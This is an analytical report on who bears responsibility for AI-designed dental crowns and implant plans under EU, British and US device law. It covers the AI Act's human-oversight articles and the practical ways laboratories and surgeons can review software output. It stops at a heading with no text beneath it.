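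MHRA's *Examples of statements for custom-made medical devices* (2020) identifies the dental laboratory as the manufacturer. For a device such as a crown, the laboratory's statement names the patient, the prescriber and the laboratory, lists the features from the prescription, and declares that the device meets the relevant requirements or explains why it is still safe. The required contents don't include who checked the design or whether software proposed it, so a patient can't tell from the statement whether anyone inspected the margin line.

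The laboratory also has to report incidents in which a device's design poses a serious risk to public health, but it does not have to report ordinary returns for adjustment or fitting. Dentists could therefore send back many crowns with high cusps without the regulator knowing.

It is disputed whether dentists who mill their own crowns must register with the MHRA. In *MHRA registration and dental device manufacture*, Griffin (2025) argues that they must, because milling is manufacture wherever it happens. Griffin is treasurer of the Dental Technologists' Association, whose members compete with dentists who mill chairside. The NHSBSA, which administers payments to NHS dentists, also tells practices that make ceramic restorations chairside to register.

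The MHRA's more recent guidance, *Registration of medical devices* (2026), instead makes registration voluntary for organisations that put devices into service without placing them on the market. In one example, a private hospital that makes dental implants only for its own patients need not register, while a laboratory that sells implants must. None of the examples covers chairside crowns, but the same reasoning would probably exempt a practice that mills only for its own patients. The MHRA does describe the hospital as manufacturing its implants, which supports Griffin's point about the word.

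The General Dental Council (GDC) registers both dentists and technicians and sets their professional duties. Under its *Guidance on Scope of Practice* (2025), technicians make devices to a prescription and are responsible for the quality and safety of devices that leave the laboratory. Every registrant is responsible for their own decisions and should do only work for which they have the training, competence and insurance. A technician who approves bridges without being able to judge them could breach this guidance even if every bridge turned out well.

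Dental Technician's *Things you should know about your legal responsibilities* (2017) reprints 2013 guidance from the General Dental Council (GDC) that a UK registrant who has a device made abroad takes on the technician's responsibilities for it. The GDC's *Direct-to-consumer orthodontics* also says that outsourcing brings extra duties, including checking that the manufacturer has complied with device law. It adds that a dentist who relies on someone else's information is wholly responsible for the resulting judgement. This statement is about orthodontic treatment, but a surgeon who relies on an outside centre's implant plan is in a similar position.

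The General Dental Council (GDC) has not yet decided how these duties apply to AI. Its consultation *The Framework for Professionalism* (2026), which closed in August, proposed that professionals should understand the technology they use, its limitations and their own responsibility. Dental Protection, which defends dentists in complaints and disciplinary cases, welcomed this in its *Submission to the consultation on the GDC's proposed Framework for Professionalism* (2026), but called it broad and asked for guidance on how much scrutiny AI output needs. It warned that standards written to allow flexible judgement are applied more rigidly in an investigation.

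### The United States: exempt laboratories and registered importers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates most dental laboratories less strictly than other device makers. FDA Law Blog's *Once Bitten, Twice Shy* explains that the agency exempted qualifying laboratories from registering and listing their products after Congress expanded device law in 1976. The exemption reflects their traditional role of making prostheses to a dentist's written instructions. The article also reports a warning letter in which the FDA held a direct-to-consumer laboratory to the same requirements as other device manufacturers. The letter is an enforcement step and does not determine who must compensate a patient.

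Digital production has narrowed the exemption. According to Aegis Dental Network's *FDA Expands Laboratory Requirements* (2020), the instructions for some FDA-cleared products require a "validated milling center". A laboratory that acts as one has to register and follow the FDA's quality rules.

Dentists who make devices solely for their own practice are also exempt from registration. US federal regulations limit the main exemptions to people located in the United States (eCFR). Foreign laboratories that export to the US and the US laboratories that import from them must register, according to Aegis Dental Network's *Straight Talk* (2013). LMT's *FDA "Discovers" Dental Laboratories* traces the FDA's interest in imports to 2004, when the agency worried that foreign restorations might contain materials it had not approved.

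FDA's *Product Classification* lists resin crowns and bridges from foreign laboratories under enforcement discretion, meaning that FDA chooses not to enforce some requirements. The agency does not exempt them from its rules on manufacturing practice.

In federal law, eCFR's *Exemption from premarket notification* covers a custom device made for a patient named in a dentist's written order, if the device also meets the statutory definition. The states license dentists and set their own rules for laboratory orders, so what an order must contain depends on where the dentist practises.

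### One failed crown under three systems

Suppose a dentist orders a zirconia crown from a local laboratory and sends a clear scan. The laboratory uploads the scan to a cloud service, whose software draws the margin line 0.5 mm short of the true edge. A technician at an overseas design centre approves the proposal. The laboratory mills the crown and the dentist cements it. Two years later, the patient has decay at the gap.

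| | EU | Great Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriber | The dentist, if the order gives specific design characteristics | The dentist | The dentist |
| Manufacturer | The laboratory, if it sells the crown under its own name | The laboratory | The laboratory makes the crown but may be exempt from registration |
| Overseas technician who approves the file | Neither prescriber nor manufacturer | Outside the GDC's reach unless registered with it | Approves a file and exports no device, so the import rules may not apply |
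| If the overseas centre had also made the crown | The laboratory is still the manufacturer if it markets the crown as its own | The registrant who sent the work abroad takes on the technician's responsibilities | The centre and the importing laboratory must both register |

In all three systems, the person who made the decisive judgement has the fewest obligations. The British rule on outsourcing partly closes this gap, but the 2013 guidance refers to sub-contracting the manufacture of an appliance, and it is unclear whether approving a design file counts as manufacture if a British laboratory then mills the crown.

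The table does not show who should pay for the patient's treatment, which depends on the cause of the decay, the law where the patient lives, and the contracts between the companies. In this example the scan was clear, so the software and the technician got the line wrong, and the laboratory and the dentist each missed a later chance to find the gap. If blood had hidden the edge in the scan, the error would have begun with the dentist. The patient will probably complain to the dentist first, because the dentist is the only one of these people they have met. The dentist may then try to recover the cost from the laboratory, and the laboratory from the design centre or the software company.

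### Hart's case for a licensed overseer

Hart (2026), in *The Future of Surgical Guide Planning*, argues that a licensed and insured dental provider must keep oversight of implant planning. Hart, a retired prosthodontist writing in the journal of the Colorado Dental Association, accepts that AI can align the scans, label the anatomy, plan the implant's position and design the guide in minutes. The studies of Relu's software support this for single implants in favourable cases.

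He then argues that AI lacks clinical judgement and cannot understand how soft tissue behaves, anticipate the needs of the future crown, or consider tooth grinding, medical history and the patient's wishes about appearance. He overstates the point about the crown, since he also says that AI places implants to suit the planned restoration. His point about soft tissue is better supported, since Dawood and colleagues also want future models to take it into account.

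Scans don't show a patient's medical history or wishes. Software, a technician or a licensed dentist at another practice would all lack this information if they worked only from the scans. This part of the argument supports review by someone who knows the patient, not merely someone with a licence.

Hart also objects to offshore planning services because, he writes, their staff are often technicians or engineers who have no US licence, malpractice cover or clinical training and can't properly supervise AI plans. He gives no figures on their errors. A licence is some evidence of training, and it lets a regulator discipline a careless planner. But it doesn't guarantee experience in planning. The less experienced dentists who left planning to others in Kim and colleagues' survey were presumably licensed, and an engineer who checks twenty CBCT scans a day might be better at finding a mistraced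 nerve canal than a dentist who places five implants a year.

On accountability, Hart argues that AI carries no insurance and cannot explain a complication to a patient or testify in court. These points are true, but they concern what happens after an injury. They also don't fully support his case. A licensed surgeon already operates on every patient who receives an offshore plan, so if a licence and insurance were enough, those cases would already have adequate oversight. Hart evidently wants more, since he describes a clinician who edits the AI's output directly and reviews the anatomy.

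Finally, Hart claims, without explaining why, that the need for human oversight grows as the software becomes more powerful. More capable software may make fewer errors, although the remaining ones could be harder to spot. His conclusion is sound if the overseer knows the patient, can read the scans and can change the plan before anyone prints the guide.

### Whether liability makes a surgeon better at finding errors

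Every surgical report from exoplan ends with a disclaimer that gives the surgeon "full medical responsibility" for developing and using the guide, along with the instruments, implants and sleeves. exocad quotes the disclaimer as existing safety advice in its safety notice about exoplan 3.1. The disclaimer also tells surgeons to check that the report lists the intended parts and that these match the parts on the tray.

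According to the disclaimer, this responsibility belonged to the dentist in India whose report listed drills that were too short, but the dentist didn't notice the error before treatment. One case can't show that responsibility has no effect on how carefully surgeons check.

The disclaimer also states that the report draws on information from the makers of the implants, sleeves and surgical kits. But exocad itself had developed the Straumann library that listed the wrong drill handle. A surgeon who trusted the report because the data seemed to come from Straumann would have been wrong about where the data came from. According to the notice, a patient could be injured if a user unfamiliar with the guided protocol followed the faulty steps. The disclaimer can't give a surgeon the knowledge of the protocol that would protect that patient.

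Defenders of clear liability can reply that it gives surgeons a reason to acquire that knowledge. If responsibility is vague, the surgeon and the planner may each assume that the other checks the drills. The British Dental Association similarly warns that dental professionals are accountable if an AI tool's advice is wrong. A surgeon who expects to pay for an injury has good reason to take a course, choose a better planning centre, or refuse a guide that arrives without its plan.

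A simple calculation shows how far this reply goes. Let *p* be the chance that a guide has a harmful fault, *s* the chance that the surgeon's check finds it, and *L* what the surgeon would lose if it injured the patient. The check then saves the surgeon an average of

p × s × L

per case. Suppose that one guide in a hundred is faulty, an injury would cost the surgeon $50,000, and a surgeon who can't interpret the drill list finds 2% of the faults. The check is worth $10, which is less than the cost of a few minutes of a surgeon's time. Doubling the liability raises its value to only $20. If training raises the detection rate to 50%, the check is worth $250 at the original level of liability.

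These figures are invented, but they show why liability works best on errors a surgeon can already recognise, such as an implant box that doesn't match the plan. Liability can also encourage training, since the trained surgeon in this example saves $240 more per case. But a surgeon who wrongly believes they catch most errors will see little reason to take a course, and when faults are rare, they may not discover their mistake for years.

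Making the surgeon responsible could also give the software company less reason to remove faults, although exocad did act on these. In April 2026 it withdrew the faulty libraries and added a warning for anyone who tried to use one, but users could still click "Continue" at their own risk. In May it announced a release that would block the withdrawn libraries and said it would disable the affected older versions.

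## What the law requires of design software and its human oversight

The program that proposes a crown can itself be a medical device, separate from the crown. If so, its manufacturer has duties under device law and, in the EU, may also have duties under the AI Act, the general law on artificial intelligence that entered into force in August 2024. Article 14 of the Act sets out what a person overseeing an AI system must be able to do, but it applies only to "high-risk AI systems". Whether a dental program is high-risk is determined in several legal steps, starting with how the manufacturer describes the product.

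### How a program becomes high-risk

A device's intended purpose is the use its manufacturer states in the label, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation. If one company sold a program to display scans and another sold the same code to plan implants, the law would treat the two as different devices.

A device's intended purpose helps determine its risk class. The MDR has four classes, from I (low risk) through IIa and IIb to III (high risk), according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). Rule 11, which covers software, puts it in class IIa if people use its information to make decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The class rises to IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors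 the body has separate criteria, and all other software is class I.

The class then determines whether the device needs a conformity assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that checks whether the device meets the rules before the manufacturer attaches the CE mark and sells it. Manufacturers of class I software certify it themselves.

Article 6(1) of the AI Act builds on that result with two conditions, which the law firm Taylor Wessing sets out. First, the AI system must be a product covered by one of the listed EU laws, which include the MDR, or a safety component of such a product. Second, that product must need a third-party conformity assessment. The firm says most medical devices with AI meet both conditions, but some self-certified class I devices may not.

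Whether a product is "high-risk" therefore depends on its route to market, regardless of how often it fails. A class IIa program would be high-risk even with a perfect record, and proposing high cusps every day would not make a class I program high-risk.

An AI feature inside a larger program may count only as a component, and the EU narrowed the definition of "safety component" in July 2026. According to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, a feature has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health. Features intended solely for convenience, automation or user assistance do not have one. A warning that an implant is too close to the nerve clearly has a safety function. Automatic tracing of the nerve canal is harder to classify, because a company could sell it as a time-saver even though a bad trace can injure a patient. Both Taylor Wessing and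 White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* limit the exclusion to features whose failure would not endanger health or safety. On that reading, nerve tracing would still count as a safety component.

The same regulation postponed the high-risk rules for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The AI Act also exempts systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply, until their makers change the design significantly. Makers of implant planning software do not have to comply with Article 14 today, and some products may remain exempt after 2028 unless an update, perhaps a retrained network, ends the exemption.

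### Article 14 on a crown or implant screen

Article 14 places its main duty on the provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight must prevent or reduce the risks that remain after other precautions, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider can build oversight measures into the software, specify measures for the customer to carry out, or do both.

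The fourth paragraph lists five things the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The Act gives no dental examples, so the second and third columns of this table are an interpretation.

| What the reviewer must be able to do | Crown screen | Implant screen |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it goes wrong | A warning that proposals are unreliable if a neighbouring tooth is missing | The types of scan on which the company tested the software, and a flag where metal blurs the image |
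| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | A notice that a wrong margin line can look convincing | A notice that the displayed nerve distance depends on the software's own tracing |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | A contact map with a scale in millimetres, showing whether an overlap is deliberate | The points between which the software measures each distance, and the sleeve height that the drill list assumes |
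| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Redraw the margin, reshape the crown or start from a library tooth | Retrace the canal, move the implant or plan by hand |
| (e) Intervene, or stop the system safely | Cancel the design before the file reaches the mill | Cancel the guide before printing and withdraw earlier exports |

A screen with only a picture of a crown and an "approve" button would probably not meet (a) and (c), because the reviewer would have no measurements and no information about when the software tends to fail. It is less clear whether the screen would meet (d). A reviewer who closes the window has decided not to use the output, which is one of the options in (d), so a provider could argue that it doesn't need a "reject" button. exocad's rating form fits the purpose of (d) better, because it loads a library tooth if the user rejects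 the proposal and the user can carry on working.

However, Article 14 applies to the whole system as supplied. A service with only an "approve" button might comply if it also provided a manual describing known failures, a measuring tool, and a file the customer could edit before milling. But if the customer could open the file only after approving the design, they would still be basing their approval on a picture.

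Clause (b), on awareness of automation bias, may be the easiest to satisfy on paper, because a sentence in the manual might be enough. But a technician can read that sentence, agree with it and still approve a convincing but incorrect margin line.

Clause (e) seems to be written for machines that act continuously. Stopping a program during the 90 seconds it takes to propose a crown doesn't protect anyone, because the design can't hurt a patient until someone makes the crown. In dental work, the useful place for a stop is between approval and manufacture. This matters most for services that go from scan to finished guide without a pause, because the surgeon may have no chance to stop the process.

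### What Article 26 requires of the practice or laboratory

The AI Act calls a business that uses an AI system in its work a deployer. Under Article 26, deployers of high-risk systems must follow the provider's instructions. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

These requirements cover several of the conditions for substantive approval. Article 26 names competence and authority, and Article 14 is meant to ensure that reviewers have the information they need. Neither mentions time or a standard for judging the design. The "support" required by Article 26 arguably includes enough time, and a laboratory that allowed 30 seconds for each implant plan would have trouble showing that it supported its reviewers. But Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources, so it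 doesn't prohibit a daily quota.

Deployers have other duties that would affect dental work:

- As far as they control the input, they must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A practice that sends a CBCT blurred by movement could breach this duty before any software runs.
- They must monitor the system, report risks and serious incidents, and stop using it if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health.
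- They must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months.

If the logs recorded when a reviewer opened and approved each case, an inspector could use them to find approvals that took only ten seconds. But the Act requires logs to record start and end times only for certain biometric systems, so a dental provider could leave them out.

Article 26 may also not cover the surgeon, who is best placed to stop an injury, when an outside centre plans the implant and prints the guide. The centre uses the software, so it is the deployer and would have to appoint a competent overseer. A surgeon who only receives the guide probably isn't a deployer, so the Act would not require the surgeon to look at the plan, though professional rules might.

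### Three products

The classes in the next table come from applying Rule 11 to typical products. Buyers can ask a manufacturer for its declaration of conformity, which shows the class it has claimed for a particular program. The CE mark also gives a clue to the class. A four-digit number beside the mark identifies the notified body that took part, and no number means that the manufacturer certified the product itself.

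| Product | Likely class under the present Rule 11 | Notified body | High-risk under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service that proposes crowns | I or IIa, depending on intended purpose | Only if IIa | Only if IIa |
| Planner that places implants on a CBCT | At least IIa, probably IIb | Yes | Yes |
| Laboratory's own crown tool, used only in-house | May not be a separate device | Usually not | Probably not |

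Manufacturers and notified bodies may disagree about whether a crown shape from the cloud service is information used to decide on treatment. A manufacturer can argue that it is not, because the dentist has already decided to fit a crown and the software only helps to make it, as a milling machine does. A notified body might answer that the dentist still has to decide whether to fit this particular crown. The manufacturer's argument is stronger if the service returns only a shape, and weaker if it also reports that the tooth is badly prepared, because the dentist may then cut away more of the tooth.

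A crown design tool in class I would fall outside Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act. The crown itself would not change this, since a custom-made crown doesn't need a notified body either. The manufacturer would still have to meet the MDR's general safety requirements, which apply to every class. The AI Act's article on AI literacy would also apply, because it covers users of any AI system. According to White & Case, since July 2026 businesses have only had to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, whereas previously they had to ensure a sufficient level of it.

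The implant planner is a much easier case. Surgeons use its output to decide where to drill, and a bad decision can damage a nerve or lead to a second operation to remove the implant. Permanent numbness might justify class III. The class affects how closely a notified body examines the product, but classes IIa, IIb and III all require that examination, so the planner is high-risk under Article 6(1) in any of them.

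The third product is a network that a laboratory has trained on its own old cases and uses only for its own crowns. The laboratory could treat it as production equipment and validate it under the quality system it already needs as a maker of custom-made devices. If the tool is a medical device, the laboratory could claim the MDR's in-house exemption, but only if it qualifies as a health institution. Neither route involves a notified body. If both arguments failed and the tool were in class IIa, the laboratory would need a notified body and would be both provider and deployer. Neither argument would apply if the laboratory sold the tool to other laboratories, because that would put it on the market as a product.

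Two laboratories could thus have equally faulty margin lines, and the AI Act might require only one of them to appoint a trained reviewer. This is tolerable for crowns as long as the dentist does a careful try-in. Implant-planning software, whose errors are harder to reverse, does at least fall under the stricter rules.

### A proposal that would change the chain

In December 2025 the Commission proposed changes to two of these steps in a bill, COM(2025) 1023. One change would move the MDR from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, the list of product laws referred to in Article 6(1). Most of the Act, including Articles 14 and 26, does not apply directly to products under Section B. The Commission would instead set AI requirements within device law, using powers the bill would give it.

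Parliament had already sought this change in the negotiations over Regulation 2026/1744. According to Taylor Wessing, the May 2026 compromise instead left medical devices under both laws, although the EU took machinery out of the full high-risk regime. The Commission received a narrower power to limit AI Act requirements where another law already gives equivalent protection.

The EU has not yet adopted the separate bill. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June, records that several member states supported a single framework for medical AI, while some wanted to add to the Commission's proposed powers. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that Parliament's public health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026 by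 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. The committee wants to remove duplicate requirements and have the Commission write tailored rules for AI devices. It also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. The full Parliament expects to vote between 14 and 17 December, and negotiations with the Council would follow. Until the EU adopts a final text, medical devices stay in Section A and the date of 2 August 2028 still applies.

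Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected to the earlier attempt because patient safeguards would depend on later acts and standards whose timing and scope were not guaranteed. The objection also applies to the new bill. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, which gives the industry's view, answers that device law could take over the AI Act's requirements, including those in Articles 14 and 26, and that notified bodies would then assess them in their clinical context. It concedes that critics are right to worry about a period in which neither set of rules clearly applies. Osborne Clarke (2026), another law firm, likewise expects requirements for human oversight to survive the reform.

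The industry's answer addresses the content of the rules better than their timing. One assessment of an implant planner by people who understand CBCT might be more useful than two assessments. But if the move took effect and the replacement rules weren't ready by August 2028, makers of implant planners would have no specific duty to design for human oversight.

The other change would rewrite Rule 11, and its effect is disputed. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* (2026) expects some software to move to a lower class. COCIR's *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* (2026), a paper from the trade association for medical imaging and health IT companies, argues that the new rule would leave no software in class I. The draft first puts software in class I, then assigns software for a disease or condition "in a non-serious situation" to class IIa. A decayed tooth that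 needs a crown seems to fit that description. If COCIR is right, some crown design software could need review by a notified body for the first time, even though the bill is meant to reduce paperwork.

COCIR's alternative would classify software partly by whether it is used under human oversight. In the version COCIR prefers, software used in a serious situation would be in class IIa if a healthcare professional oversees it and in class IIb if not. Crown software would probably be in class I either way. COCIR argues that a professional who can reject the output reduces the risk, and that authorities could check whether the oversight is "clinically meaningful rather than merely formal".

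COCIR's draft rule omits that condition and depends only on whether the manufacturer intends the output to be used with oversight. COCIR criticises the Commission's draft because manufacturers could influence their class by writing that software "informs" treatment instead of "driving" it. COCIR's own draft has the same weakness, because a company could obtain the lower class for its implant planner by writing "for review by a surgeon" in the intended purpose, even if most surgeons approved plans without opening the scan. Under the current Rule 11, a promise of human review doesn't lower the class.

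### The United States

The FDA also classifies devices by intended use and risk, but it treats crown design and implant planning differently. Its category for crown design, "optical impression systems for CAD/CAM", covers scanners and software that record the shape of teeth for making restorations. This category is in class II, the middle of three classes, and is exempt from premarket notification, or 510(k), the procedure in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. So a company can usually sell crown design software in the US without the FDA examining it first, though the FDA's quality rules still apply. Software for designing abutments, the parts that connect crowns to implants, needs a 510(k).

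The exemption may not cover generative software, because it excludes devices that work by a fundamentally different technology from others of their type. The regulation's example is a surgical instrument that cuts with a laser instead of a blade. A company could argue that a trained network only produces the same surface file faster, but an opponent could reply that generating a new tooth is a different technology from choosing a stored one. The company's argument seems stronger when a technician edits the software's proposals, because the technician then works much as before.

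Implant planners that process CBCT images generally fall under "medical image management and processing systems", also in class II, and need a 510(k). The FDA's definition covers software that processes images for a trained practitioner to interpret, and mentions segmentation and the alignment of different images. The category therefore assumes a competent reader, but substantial equivalence compares two products and doesn't establish how many mistraced nerve canals that reader would find.

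Two cleared planners, exoplan and ImplaStation, have the built-in safeguards that Innolitics describes. These safeguards depend on the software's own data. A secondary summary of Nobel Biocare's clearance K231898 reports only bench testing, which is done without patients. Bench tests can show that software measures a distance correctly, but they can't show whether a surgeon would notice if it measured to the wrong structure.

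Under US law, some software that gives recommendations to clinicians is not a medical device if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for each recommendation. Congress excluded software that analyses medical images from this exception, so planning software that analyses CBCT scans doesn't qualify, however clearly it explains its plans.

### The United Kingdom

The AI Act does not apply in Great Britain, so a company that sells dental software only there has no duties under Articles 14 or 26. Great Britain's device rules still follow the older EU directives, which let manufacturers self-certify much software as class I. A British company that sells in the EU must meet EU rules for those sales. The UK government believes COM(2025) 1023 would bring EU device law, which still applies in Northern Ireland, closer to its current policy in Great Britain.

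### Whether any rule requires proof that review works

Article 14 most clearly requires that review be possible, and Article 26 adds that someone competent must do it. None of these laws sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, though several require tests that could measure that share.

Article 9 of the AI Act is the strongest candidate for a duty to test human oversight. It requires providers to test high-risk systems for compliance with the other requirements in the same part of the Act, including Article 14, which refers to effective oversight. The provider's technical documentation must also assess the human oversight measures. The Act doesn't prescribe a method, so notified bodies could interpret these duties differently. A strict one could conclude that the maker of an implant planner has to give surgeons faulty plans and count how many they find. A lenient one could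 accept a written argument that the nerve canal is visible and the user can edit the plan. The wording favours the strict reading, but the lenient one costs less to meet. The technical standards now in preparation may settle which reading applies before August 2028.

Existing device law could also prompt manufacturers to test whether users catch design errors. The MDR requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of use errors and take account of their users' training, and many follow IEC 62366-1, an international standard that includes testing hazardous tasks with representative users. What these tests show depends on which tasks the manufacturer considers hazardous. If the list includes a surgeon failing to notice a misplaced nerve canal, the test measures review directly, but if it covers only problems such as failing to find the export menu, planning software could pass without anyone having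 looked for a clinical error. The FDA's quality rules similarly require companies to validate that a design meets its users' needs, including for crown software that is exempt from a 510(k), and they leave companies much the same choice about what to test.

All these tests take place before sale, with users whom the company selects and who know they are taking part in a test. Article 26 will require a laboratory or practice that uses a high-risk system to monitor how the system operates, but not to measure how many defective designs its own reviewers approve.

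## How review can be arranged to catch more errors

A laboratory or practice can test and improve its own review whether or not the law requires it. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that an object matches its design, from validation, which checks that the design suits the person who will use it.

Glidewell's measuring cameras verify that a milled crown matches its approved design. They can reject a badly milled crown, which the system then sends to be milled again, but they pass a crown whose cusp is too high if the error is already in the approved file. Azernikov writes that the company can confirm that a crown matches its design, but that making sure the design is right for each patient is a difficult problem it has worked on for over a decade.

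Similarly, scanning a printed surgical guide and comparing it with its design file would reveal warping, but not a design error such as a sleeve that points at the nerve.

### Automatic checks and hard stops

Design software can measure thickness, contacts and distances across a whole design in seconds and catch errors that break a numerical limit. However, someone has to choose the limit. exocad's *Set Minimum Thickness* describes a slider for crown thickness and warns users not to go below what the material requires. If a technician sets the value too low, a crown can meet it and still be too thin.

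Limits for the nerve have a similar weakness. According to Nobel Biocare's *DTX Studio™ Implant Warnings*, the program warns when an implant comes too close to an annotated nerve. The default distance is 1.5 mm around the implant and 3 mm at its tip, and users can increase it. The program saves this setting on the computer, so a plan that triggers a warning on the planner's computer may trigger none on the surgeon's. One remedy is to print the limit in the planning report, as exocad's sample report does. That report lists a minimum of 1.16 mm between implants and structures such as the nerve canal, so a surgeon who wants the 2 mm that Werny and colleagues recommend can see that the setting is too low.

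Some checks stop the user from continuing, while others only give a warning. Nobel Biocare's program won't produce a guide if two sleeves collide or if nobody has corrected a failed scan alignment, but it lets the user proceed with an implant near a nerve. Medit's *Error and Warning Messages* describes both kinds of check in crown software. The program blocks an adjustment that would break the minimum thickness, but after warning about a doubtful alignment, it displays the prompt "Do you still want to continue?"

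A hard stop makes sense when no clinical judgement could justify continuing, as when the drill list was written for a different sleeve height. It makes less sense when an implant is planned close to a nerve, because the surgeon may have a good reason for placing it there.

exocad moved from warnings to hard stops over three years. After it found the faulty Bicon library in April 2023, its software displayed a message that the library was "unsigned", and exocad told users to click "cancel" and not "continue". That August it used the same message to withdraw several Straumann libraries, because the program was mishandling the information in them, then blocked every uncorrected copy of the program from 19 October. In 2026 the message described the withdrawn libraries as "unofficially extended/changed", until a new release refused to load them at all.

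A surgeon can't tell from any of these descriptions that the hole could be 2 mm too deep. "Unofficially changed" sounds like a licensing problem, and exocad had developed the 2026 libraries itself. A surgeon in a hurry could reasonably have clicked "continue".

Hard stops have drawbacks too. A surgeon whose program won't start has to update it before finishing a plan, and the update may have faults of its own. In 2023, exocad told users to install the versions that it disabled in 2026, after one of them gave the dentist in India drills that were too short. Blocking also works only after someone has identified the fault.

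### Warnings while the patient is in the chair

Glidewell's software can notify the dentist of a badly prepared tooth before the patient leaves. Dandy, an American dental laboratory, offers a similar check. Its *Manage Prep Issues Using AI Scan Review* says the software takes less than 30 seconds to look for undercuts, where the tooth's shape would stop a rigid crown from sliding on, and for places with too little room for the chosen material. The software shades these areas purple. The dentist can recut the tooth and scan it again in minutes, whereas the same correction a week later takes another appointment.

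Dentists can override the warning, but Dandy's *How to use AI Scan Review* describes prompts that ask them for a reason. Those who agree with the warning but continue anyway must pay for a reduction coping, a small cap that shows where to trim the tooth at the next visit, and they lose the crown's warranty. The coping is optional for those who disagree. This gives a dentist who is short of time a financial reason to say they disagree.

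Dandy (2025) says in its launch statement that the tool reduces remakes, but gives no rates. The same software proposes the margin line, so a misplaced line could affect its search for undercuts. Dandy advises dentists to check the scan again even after the tool passes it.

Similar tools exist for CBCT. Inside Dentistry's *The Strategic Value of Real-Time CBCT Validation* (2025) describes software that assesses a scan's quality as soon as it is taken. Repeating a scan exposes the patient to more X-rays, so it is worth doing only if the blurred part matters to the plan.

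### Marking the margin before seeing the proposal

A technician could mark eight points along the edge of the prepared tooth before the software displays its own margin line, then look again wherever the two differ. Before opening the plan, a surgeon could write down the minimum distance from the nerve and trace the canal on a few slices. Both steps would help counter automation bias and anchoring by giving the reviewer an independent answer to compare with the software's.

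The evidence from other fields is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises experiments in which interruptions, such as having people commit to an answer first, reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But three such interventions failed in a study of 373 people assessing the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective interventions frustrating or cumbersome. A frustrated technician may place the eight points carelessly, so this step is best kept for margins that are hard to see.

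There is better evidence that deliberately correcting the margin line helps, at least with some software. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of the marginal and internal gaps in 3D-printed interim crowns*, scanned a model molar ten times and printed crowns from automatic margin lines and from lines that an operator had corrected. With the design program Dentbird, correction reduced the average gap at the crown's edge from 117 to 82 µm. With CEREC, the gap fell only from 79 to 75 µm, which could be due to chance. The operator saw the automatic line first, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of marking the line before seeing the automatic one.

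### More time for difficult cases

A laboratory can spend more time reviewing cases that are likely to go wrong. Suppose a technician spends eight minutes on each crown in the most difficult fifth and two minutes on each of the rest. The technician can then review 150 crowns in an eight-hour day, 30 of them difficult. That is fewer than the 200 a day that Glidewell's fastest designers complete, but far more than the 40 to 50 completed manually.

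The laboratory can identify many difficult cases before the software proposes a design. *Mapping the Influence of Artificial Intelligence in Prosthodontics* reports that margin detection routinely fails when the margin lies below the gum and blood or saliva obscures it. Hlaing and colleagues found failures in front teeth with gaps or a deep overbite, which is a reason to treat those cases as difficult too.

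The strongest evidence for this approach comes from breast screening. In the MASAI trial, AI risk scores determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites the trial as evidence that AI can cut radiologists' workload by up to 44% without reducing the number of cancers detected.

The software's confidence in its output is a poor basis for choosing which cases a person should review. In *Beyond Ground Truth* (2026), a dental segmentation model's confidence remained high when it had marked almost nothing. Better measures of uncertainty can still send many cases to a person. In *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026), they flagged 26% to 35% of brain structures.

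Labelling a case as low-risk may also change how people review it. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists could see the AI's "normal" tag before opening a case, and some read all the normal cases together in a list designed for speed. A laboratory with a faster queue for low-risk designs therefore needs to measure how many errors its technicians miss there.

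### A second reviewer

A second person can catch a lapse of attention by the first, and may be more willing to overrule software than to overrule a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that after a wrong first opinion, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if the opinion came from AI instead of a person. Overall accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8% versus 85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms. Disagreements also take time to resolve. In a trial that the study cites, replacing one of two radiologists with AI increased the number of cases needing arbitration by 38%.

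Additional reviewers can still miss errors. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study in which doctors who reviewed one another's radiotherapy plans missed 45% of simulated errors. Having a second technician review an ordinary crown is probably not worth the time, because the dentist checks the crown again at try-in. Spending several more minutes on a second review is easier to justify for an implant plan, especially if the second reviewer opens the CBCT before seeing the plan or the first reviewer's verdict.

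### Testing reviewers with planted errors

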